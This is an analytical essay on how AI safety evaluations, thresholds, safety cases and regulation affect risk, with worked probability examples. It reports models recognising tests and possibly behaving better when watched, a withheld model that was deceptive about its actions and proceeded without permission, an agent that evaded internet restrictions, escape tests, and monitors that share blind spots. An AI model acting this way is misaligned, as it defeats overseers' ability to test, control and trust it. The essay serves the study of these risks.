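A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This doesn't prove that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but it makes good results harder to interpret. If recognition lowered the detection rate in the example from 80% to 50%, the test would flag fewer models, and the developer might conclude that its models were getting safer.

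OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible, but it works only if the developer can tell when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Testers can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to bring out its abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve AI companies' safety policies, only seven of which include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities.

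A valid result is useful only if it reaches the people who make decisions. OpenAI was slow to act on the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in partly because those signs didn't reach its decision-makers. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since left the company. He thinks its rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

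Staff may also hesitate to report bad news. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and they warned that this could discourage others from speaking openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but whether the remaining staff report problems depends on what they believe happened, and they may be cautious even if OpenAI's account is right.

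One remedy is to bring in outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms seem to make it hard to hide a bad result completely, though readers may learn only that something is missing.

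### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act. Compute is easy to measure, even before training starts, but it is a weak indicator of danger, so they recommend using it only to choose which models to examine more closely. A capability threshold is something a model can do that should trigger stronger safeguards. A risk threshold directly specifies what probability of a given level of harm is too high.

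Other industries set risk thresholds as numbers. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because each new model might seem to add only a little if it were compared with last year's.

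A regulator can justify a capability threshold by deriving it from a risk threshold. Suppose it decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a terrorist epidemic, which Righetti put at about 0.15% without AI. In his model, raising the share of science graduates who could make a virus by one percentage point would add 66,000 capable people. If there are 0.03 attempts a year per million capable people, and each attempt has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, this would add about 0.04 percentage points to the annual chance. The capability threshold would then be an increase of about 2.5 percentage points in graduates' success rate. The trial with 153 novices couldn't rule out an increase of seven points, so even if everyone accepted Righetti's model, a trial of that size couldn't show that a system was below the threshold.

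In outline, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define the risk they will accept, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine decisions on their own, and warn that a company facing a numerical limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. But without a limit, the company can decide what is acceptable after it has seen the estimate. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, since the public bears the risk.

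### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies what to do if a model crosses a threshold, before anyone knows whether one will. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an early version, praised it for specifying in advance how test results would affect development and release. Its author then retracted most of the praise because of an apparent fatal flaw and hoped that OpenAI would lower the thresholds. If no model will reach a threshold for years, a commitment to stop there has little effect until then.

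Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The wording varies, with OpenAI saying what it will require and xAI outlining thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". OpenAI's leaders can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions.

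A company can also rewrite its commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause may do little to reduce the total risk if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety in a close race, so the new policy removed the promise where it was most likely to matter. The change also made the rest of the policy less credible, because rivals and governments now know that Anthropic will revise a commitment when it becomes hard to keep.

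### Safety cases

A threshold usually lets a developer go ahead unless a test finds something dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue first that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Industries where accidents kill people have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies building the most advanced AI systems, which should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

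A model that passes the 50% test hasn't crossed any threshold, so a developer who relies only on a threshold would release it. But the model still has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss from releasing it is greater than from withholding it. A developer writing a safety case would need more evidence before releasing it.

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will examine four claims that could form part of such a case: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence against one claim would show where to look next. The claims depend on one another. For example, finding no attempts inside the company would be much less reassuring if the reasoning behind subversion weren't detectable.

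OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for how well it does. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

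*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. One team writes the safety case, and someone outside that team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a computer security flaw, undermines the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

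The individual vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a training run through. They help less if everyone with a veto is worried about the same competitor. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model with an approved training run still needs a separate argument before anyone uses it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. No failed safety case is public yet, so outsiders can't tell how often one would stop a run.

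### Did the companies act on the results?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. The second reason is an if-then commitment in operation. Once OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical abilities, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, not only in training and tests. The role of the break-in is less encouraging, since a policy meant to take effect before harm occurs should not need an intrusion into another company to trigger it.

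A clearer example of a test changing a decision came in September, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

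This was probably a fairly easy decision, though. The previous Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the withheld model wouldn't have been good for users. A company doesn't need a safety policy to withhold a product that customers would dislike. A model that customers would love but that looks dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test of such a policy.

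OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent got around internet restrictions. This set the company back more, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. On 30 November it proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross without sufficient safeguards, starting with a limit based on whether they can reliably monitor a model. One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Like computing power, perplexity is easy to compare between companies but gives little information about any particular path to harm. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

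The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make the next generation more capable, so that human researchers have time to study the new model.

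*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because the company also disclosed it in a document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is better evidence than a blog post, but it doesn't show that the delay made the next model safer, which depends on what the staff did with the extra weeks.

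### When the response is a safeguard

Companies would usually rather add a safeguard than withhold a model. In the original example, suppose the developer releases flagged models with a safeguard that costs 1 and prevents 90% of the damage. The expected loss is then 2.97, almost as low as if the developer withheld them. If the safeguard prevents only half of the damage, the expected loss is 6.17, which is worse than never releasing anything.

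The test that flagged the model can't show which of these is true, so somebody has to test the safeguard too. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated research systems. Its monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Rivals may not take on this substantial expense, which is a good reason to want a rule that applies to every company.

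### From a rule to changed behaviour

A law reduces risk only if it requires something useful, companies comply, someone detects and penalises those that don't, and companies' decisions change as a result. In the example, the developer who bore a tenth of the damage released a flagged model because releasing it cost 4.7 and pausing cost 5. An expected penalty of more than 0.3 for releasing would reverse the decision. So would a rule that made every company wait, if pausing then cost the developer only 2 because it no longer lost customers to rivals.

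The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models. Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached, so they have to think about the next threshold before crossing it. They must also model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are. A company could submit a crude risk model, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had broken the rule. Agreed standards for estimating risk would make the Code easier to enforce.

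California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, so the law is only as strict as the framework it enforces, and a company worried about penalties has a reason to promise less.

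In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in response to both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) says that its existing Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally when the risk is that they might evade oversight. This shows that OpenAI took the documentation requirements seriously, but to show that the laws changed its behaviour, we would need to find a decision that would have gone the other way without them. OpenAI mentions neither law in its August explanation of its training pause.

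The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no enforcement. The US president and six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says that its November agreements with the four assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord, which thezvi finds plausible. But on 12 September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and the November agreements give less than that. The accord may have helped bring the assessors in, or it may have given OpenAI a promise that was easier to keep than Altman's.

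Amodei wants Congress to go much further and require risk assessments when a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government-approved testers would examine the models, and authorities could block training or deployment. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. These rules would cover internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in began, and would impose the delay on every American competitor. They aren't law yet. Even if they were, the regulator would need staff who could recognise a weak safety case, and foreign developers might carry on regardless.

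### How governance research has its effect

In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), GovAI's founder Allan Dafoe described two ways governance research can matter. In the product model, researchers study a problem and give a decision-maker an answer, such as a draft rule. In the field-building model, which he thinks captures much more of the value, research also trains people, connects them and earns them credibility. Then, when an unexpected decision comes up, someone who understands it already works in government or at a company.

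The spread of company safety policies looks like a success for the product model, since the idea clearly reached the people who make decisions. METR introduced it in 2023, sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to write such policies, and SB 53 later made them compulsory for large developers. But companies might have written something similar without METR, and the policies reduce risk only if companies follow them.

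Dafoe's second model is harder to check, because people in any field can claim that its value will come later. If the model is right, though, people who trained in the field should hold positions where they influence important decisions, and those decisions should differ from the ones that people without the training make in similar circumstances. Counting the people in such positions is easy, but testing whether the decisions differ would take interviews and records of how officials and executives reached them, and companies rarely publish those records.

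### Does evaluation restrain release or legitimise it?

One view is that evaluation mostly makes releases look responsible. Companies choose the tests, interpret the results, add some safeguards and then release nearly everything, and a long safety report reassures officials who might otherwise have objected. The opposite view is that evaluation makes conditional commitments possible, because a company can't promise to stop at a dangerous capability unless it can recognise one.

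Which view the arithmetic supports depends on what would have happened without the test and on who is relying on it. If a developer would otherwise release its model, heeding even a mediocre test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5.7. If a regulator would otherwise block the model but allows it because it passed the same test, the expected loss rises from 5 to 5.7.

At present companies release models by default, and few governments have shown that they would block one. This strengthens the case for evaluation, because a test can change a planned release, as happened with the withheld Astra model. The worry about legitimacy will grow if governments gain the power to block models but base their decisions on tests designed by the companies. A regulator should then ask how many dangerous models the test would miss before accepting a pass as evidence of safety. Developers could help by testing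 models deliberately made dangerous and publishing how many pass.

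## What can stop a safety measure from reducing the harm?

A safety measure can work as intended at one step and still leave the total risk almost unchanged. Attackers may go around it, or it may fail in the same cases as other safeguards. Someone else might have done the same work anyway. People may respond to the extra safety by taking more risk, and the measure may make one pathway to harm less likely but another more likely. A team that measures only its own step will miss most of these problems.

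### Attackers choose another route

The earlier estimate for the hospital was based on the gang trying all three ways in. Suppose instead that the gang has time for only one and picks the one most likely to work. A bought password works 30% of the time, a phishing message 20% and a software flaw 10%. A perfect spam filter then doesn't change the chance of a break-in, because the gang wasn't going to use phishing. A perfect check for stolen passwords lowers the chance only from 30% to 20%, because the gang switches to phishing. Once the hospital has the password check, though, adding the spam filter lowers the chance from 20% to 10%, because only the software flaw is left.

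Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain that fixed probabilities are unreliable for estimating terrorism risk because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can study the defences before deciding where to strike. The US Department of Homeland Security was estimating this risk much as engineers do for reactors, by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do.

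In one of their examples, terrorists can attempt attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford strong protection against one attack, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or weaker protection against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst who treats the probabilities as fixed expects the terrorists to choose B and spends everything on protecting against it. But if the terrorists can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Strong protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while weaker protection against both saves 576,000. The analyst's probabilities were reasonable given what the analyst knew, but the terrorists will know more by the time they act.

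Past success rates can also mislead about which attacks to defend against. In another of their examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B, mainly because elite attackers mostly used A and ordinary attackers mostly used B. Both groups did better with B. Elite attackers succeeded in 91% of their few B attacks and 50% of their A attacks, and ordinary attackers in 10% and 5%. If better defences against A pushed everyone towards B, the attacks they switched from A to B would succeed about twice as often. Similarly, if skilled criminals prefer one AI model and amateurs another, the success rates for the two models may mostly reflect who uses them.

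Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that limits the worst result across everything the attackers might plausibly know, and investing in infrastructure that can keep working or recover quickly. Ezell, one of the analysts they criticised, objected that they had only restated limitations his team had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that he hadn't refuted any of their examples.

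Attackers who use AI can also get around a developer's restrictions by switching models. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* reports 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed. Few of these are likely to be as capable as the best closed models, so the restrictions can still reduce harm, but only to the extent that the attacker's next-best model is less capable.

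A developer can check for substitution by looking for changes in the total number of attacks, since the number of accounts it has banned doesn't show where their owners went. If nobody has reliable totals, it can hire people to play the attackers, block their preferred route, and measure how much longer they take and how much less often they succeed. As people who defend such safeguards point out, switching often takes attackers time or makes them less likely to succeed, so blocking one route can still reduce the harm. In the hospital example, the password check removed a third of the risk even though attackers could switch, but an estimate that ignored switching would have counted all of the risk as removed.

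### Safeguards fail together

Suppose a company screens requests to its model with two filters, each of which misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, 1% of dangerous requests get past both. Now suppose that half of each filter's misses have one common cause, perhaps because both filters rely on the same AI model, which fails to recognise a certain kind of request. That blind spot lets through 5% of dangerous requests, and a few others get past both filters by chance:

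0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

The company therefore misses 5.3% of dangerous requests, more than five times what it would expect from multiplying the two filters' miss rates. A third filter with the same blind spot would barely help, because the 5% of requests in the blind spot would get past it too. The company would do better to replace one of the two filters with a worse one that misses 20% of dangerous requests but fails independently of the other, because the pair would then miss only 2%.

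Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, draw the same conclusion for research, arguing that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails when they all do. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, using theory rather than experiments, and tentatively concluded that many techniques share weaknesses, though with notable variation. One of the conditions is that developers won't accept the "safety tax", meaning the expense, lost performance and other drawbacks of making a system safe. A company in a hurry could drop several safeguards for this reason even if they were technically unrelated.

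An AI model is less likely to catch another model's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A developer that buys its monitor from a rival therefore can't assume the monitor will catch mistakes its own model would miss. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and warns that people may come to rely more on AI oversight as this happens.

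Having several models vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

The usual reply is that two filters' misses overlap only partly. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found that whether one model solved a problem correlated with whether another did, at about 0.38 to 0.65 depending on the pair. If two filters each missed 10% of dangerous requests and their misses were this strongly correlated, both would miss between 4.4% and 6.9%. The second filter would then catch roughly 30% to 55% of what the first let through, which is useful but well below the 90% expected if their misses were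 independent. The overlap may also be larger against an attacker who looks for requests that get past both filters, and the benchmark included no such attacker.

The best check is to run both safeguards on the same cases and count how often they fail together. Out of 1,000 dangerous test requests, the company would expect both filters to miss about 10 if they were independent and about 53 with the common cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for AI models, based on how often two models give the same wrong answer. Such a test can find only the common causes that the test cases trigger, so the same team shouldn't write both the filters and the cases.

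### Someone would have done it anyway

Companies want their models to follow instructions and avoid obvious mistakes, because customers won't pay for them otherwise. They therefore do some safety work even if no one funds it for safety reasons. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Dung and Mai note that it makes a model more usable at moderate cost, and that developers now include it by default. If a safety group improves this method six months before a company would have, the group's effect is six months of extra protection, which is much less than the whole improvement.

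In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure general ability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They used 12 ordinary benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a single capability score, then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

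| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. These scores would probably rise as companies trained larger models, so a group can't take credit for a rise without showing that its own work contributed. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse, so the problems those benchmarks measure are unlikely to go away as models become more capable.

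Whether a model appears safer can depend on how its calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration had a 96% correlation with the models' accuracy, and another had only 20%. A company that reported the first measure could present more accurate models as safer ones.

These correlations don't prove that capability causes the better scores, since the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work. But Ren and colleagues also found correlations of 64% to 70% on two of the benchmarks among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. That training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

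Their models are from 2024 or earlier, and many safety benchmarks are a poor guide to AI agents. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed test only isolated exchanges. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, using about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests also tended to do better on multi-step retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the team included more models, so it may not be real. Models with similar knowledge scores still differed in safety between developers. This was a small exploratory study, but it suggests that safety depends partly on developers' choices.

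*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also cites preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to manipulate or can misbehave more. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. Safety researchers can therefore fairly reply that some of what their work achieves won't come from capability improvements alone.

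They can also reply that work with commercial value is more likely to be used. If a technique makes products worse, companies have no reason to develop it themselves, but also little reason to adopt it. Researchers may never learn whether anyone uses their work. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety benchmarks were often unsure whether anyone used them.

To check for replacement, a group can compare the same model with and without the new technique, so that differences in capability don't affect the result. It should also ask companies what they were already planning, and see whether developers that never used the technique made the same progress.

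### Extra safety leads people to take more risk

Suppose AI agents cause one serious accident in every million tasks, and a new monitor halves that rate. If users then give agents 50% more tasks, the number of accidents falls by a quarter instead of a half. If they give agents twice as many, it doesn't fall at all. Developers can also offset the benefit by releasing a model sooner or letting it do more without supervision.

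There is little evidence that this happens with AI. Brown and Cox describe a similar problem with terrorism insurance. A US law protects the owners of private infrastructure from losses after a terrorist attack, which gives them less reason to make it resilient and may leave terrorists with more attractive targets. Brown and Cox argue from incentives and don't measure how much less the owners invested in resilience.

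People may relax their own precautions when a safeguard reduces a threat. *Always Account for Adaptation* gives this a little indirect support by arguing that people become more careful when a threat gets worse. Its main example is COVID-19, which most countries responded to more strongly than the writer had expected in early 2020. The essay predicts that people will adapt to AI threats too. For example, if malicious websites can hijack AI agents, people will let their agents visit only approved sites. It adds that most organisations have poor computer security because attacks have rarely done them much harm. If people do match their precautions to the threat, someone who installed a good filter for malicious websites might well drop the list of approved ones.

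None of this shows how large the effect is. Road deaths still fell after seat belts and similar measures were introduced, so if drivers took more risks because of them, the added risk didn't cancel the benefit. An AI developer can change its behaviour much more abruptly than millions of drivers, because its decision to release a model can depend on a single safeguard. In that case, releasing the model with the safeguard has to be compared with withholding it, as in the earlier example of a flagged model.

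Defenders of safeguards point out that people benefit from the extra use. A business that gives its agents twice as much work, with no more accidents than before, is better off. This is a good reply when the people who benefit also bear the risk, but most victims of a catastrophe would have had no say in the decision.

A developer can easily check for offsetting if it plans ahead. Before adding a safeguard, it can write down the intended release date, the number of users and the model's planned permissions, then see which of these change. It can also give the safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its customers and tell them about it. If those customers then give their agents more access than the other half do, the safeguard is causing some of the extra risk.

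### Helping on one pathway and hurting on another

Withholding a model's weights makes it harder for terrorists to misuse the model, but it also keeps the weights from independent safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, tries to weigh these effects for models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

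Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so his total requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. He calls the estimate very uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack.

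Greenblatt still thinks publishing would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could study and modify the models freely, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. He expects both to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. He also estimates that takeover and other AI-related causes will kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

With numbers like these, a tiny change in the chance of takeover outweighs a large number of deaths from misuse. Five years at 100,000 deaths a year is 500,000 deaths, or about 0.006% of the world's population. Publishing would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the 20% chance of takeover below 19.994%. But if it raised that chance by the same amount, it would double the harm, and Greenblatt accepts that open weights could help outsiders make AI more capable. *Open Questions On Open Weights* also warns that nobody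 can permanently align a model that anyone can download, whether against misuse or loss of control. No study could measure an effect of 0.006 percentage points, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights make takeover more or less likely.

Open weights may also help safety research less than they seem to. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and thought these researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could publish small models and withhold the largest while preserving most of the benefit to research. Companies could also give safety researchers special access to the models they withhold, and Greenblatt agrees that better access would make open weights much less valuable.

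He doesn't campaign for publishing such models, but he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against it either. He wants any company that publishes one to test it for biological risks, leave virology out of its training data and support DNA screening. Screening is attractive because it reduces deaths from misuse without taking anything away from safety researchers.

His view would change for models that speed up AI research progress to about 1.5 times its usual rate, or that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He wrote in June 2025, and open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Anyone relying on his conclusion should check whether current open models have reached either point.

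### Questions to put to a theory of change

- If this measure blocks an attacker, what will the attacker do next, and how much less likely is that to work?
- In which cases would this safeguard and the others all fail, and has anyone tested them on the same cases?
- Who would have done this work anyway, and how much later?
- Would the score have improved just as much if the developer had only made the model more capable?
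- What will developers and users do differently once they believe they are safer?
- Which other pathways does the measure affect, and how large would a bad effect there have to be to cancel the benefit?
- What change in total harm should follow if the theory is right, and by when?

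## How should kinds of safety work be ranked?

A funder with money for one more project wants to know its marginal effect, meaning how much lower the total risk would be with the project than without it. This depends on more than the size of the risk. Even an enormous risk may be a poor place to spend money if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if many people are already trying.

### Which step is cheapest to halve?

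If a harm can happen only through one sequence of steps, halving the probability of any step halves the risk. Cutting one step's probability from 80% to 40% reduces the risk as much as cutting another's from 2% to 1%. The best step to work on is therefore the one whose probability takes the fewest resources to halve.

When there are several pathways, a step that they share counts for more. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 50% chance that somebody steals the weights of a powerful AI model. After a theft, there is a 20% chance that someone uses the model for a biological attack, which would succeed 10% of the time. There is also a 10% chance that someone uses it to attack the power grid, whose defences would fail 40% of the time. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

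0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.1)(1 − 0.1 × 0.4)] ≈ 3.0%

| Step halved | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Theft of the weights (shared) | 1.5% |
| Success of a biological attack | 2.5% |
| Failure of the grid's defences | 2.0% |

Halving the chance of theft lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the grid's defences and 0.5 for the biological attack. Reducing theft is the best of the three options unless it costs more than about 1.5 times as much as the work on the grid, or three times as much as the work on biological attacks. This assumes the thief could not use a similar open-weight model instead.

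Reliability engineers often use a different measure, the Birnbaum importance of a step. It is the probability of the harm if the step were certain to happen, minus its probability if the step were impossible. For theft this is 5.9 percentage points (5.9% minus zero). For someone deciding to attack the grid it is 19.6 points (20.6% minus 1.0%), the highest of the five steps.

The two measures disagree because they compare different changes. Birnbaum importance gives the effect on total risk of taking the same number of percentage points off each step's probability. Taking one point off the chance of an attack on the grid lowers the total risk by about 0.2 points, while taking one point off the chance of theft lowers it by only 0.06. But one point is a tenth of the chance of an attack and a fiftieth of the chance of theft, so it may be much harder to achieve for the attack. If we know roughly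 how many percentage points a project would take off a step, we can multiply that number by the step's Birnbaum importance to estimate how much the project would lower the total risk. If we know only that effort tends to reduce risks by a certain fraction, comparing halvings is safer.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, also recommend comparing halvings of each step's probability, except when a step is almost certain. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, it will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, and they doubt that much could be done then to prevent it. It is better to spend money on deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food supplies for afterwards.

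### What would another million dollars add?

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, often split the marginal effect into three factors:

- Importance is how much total risk would fall for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve with 1% more resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase the resources.

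When you multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave the risk removed per extra dollar.

Suppose one field spends $500 million a year on a 3% risk, and another spends $20 million a year on a 1% risk. In both, a 1% larger budget would remove 0.1% of the risk the field works on. An extra $1 million would increase the first budget by 0.2% and the second by 5%, so it would remove 0.0006 percentage points of risk in the first field and 0.005 in the second. The extra money would therefore reduce risk about eight times as much in the second field, even though that field works on the smaller risk.

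This conclusion assumes that the two fields are equally tractable, and tractability is the hardest factor to estimate. A field may be small because people have looked at the problem and found nothing useful to do. It may also be so small that it has nobody to train newcomers, in which case the first million spent on it achieves less than the tenth. Published budgets can also mislead, because companies do some safety work for commercial reasons and rarely count it separately.

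### Why spread the money over several layers?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the path to extinction into three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all. Response makes it less likely to become global. Resilience, which they use in a narrower sense than society's general capacity to cope, makes it less likely that a global catastrophe will kill everyone or prevent a recovery. The probability of extinction is

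p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

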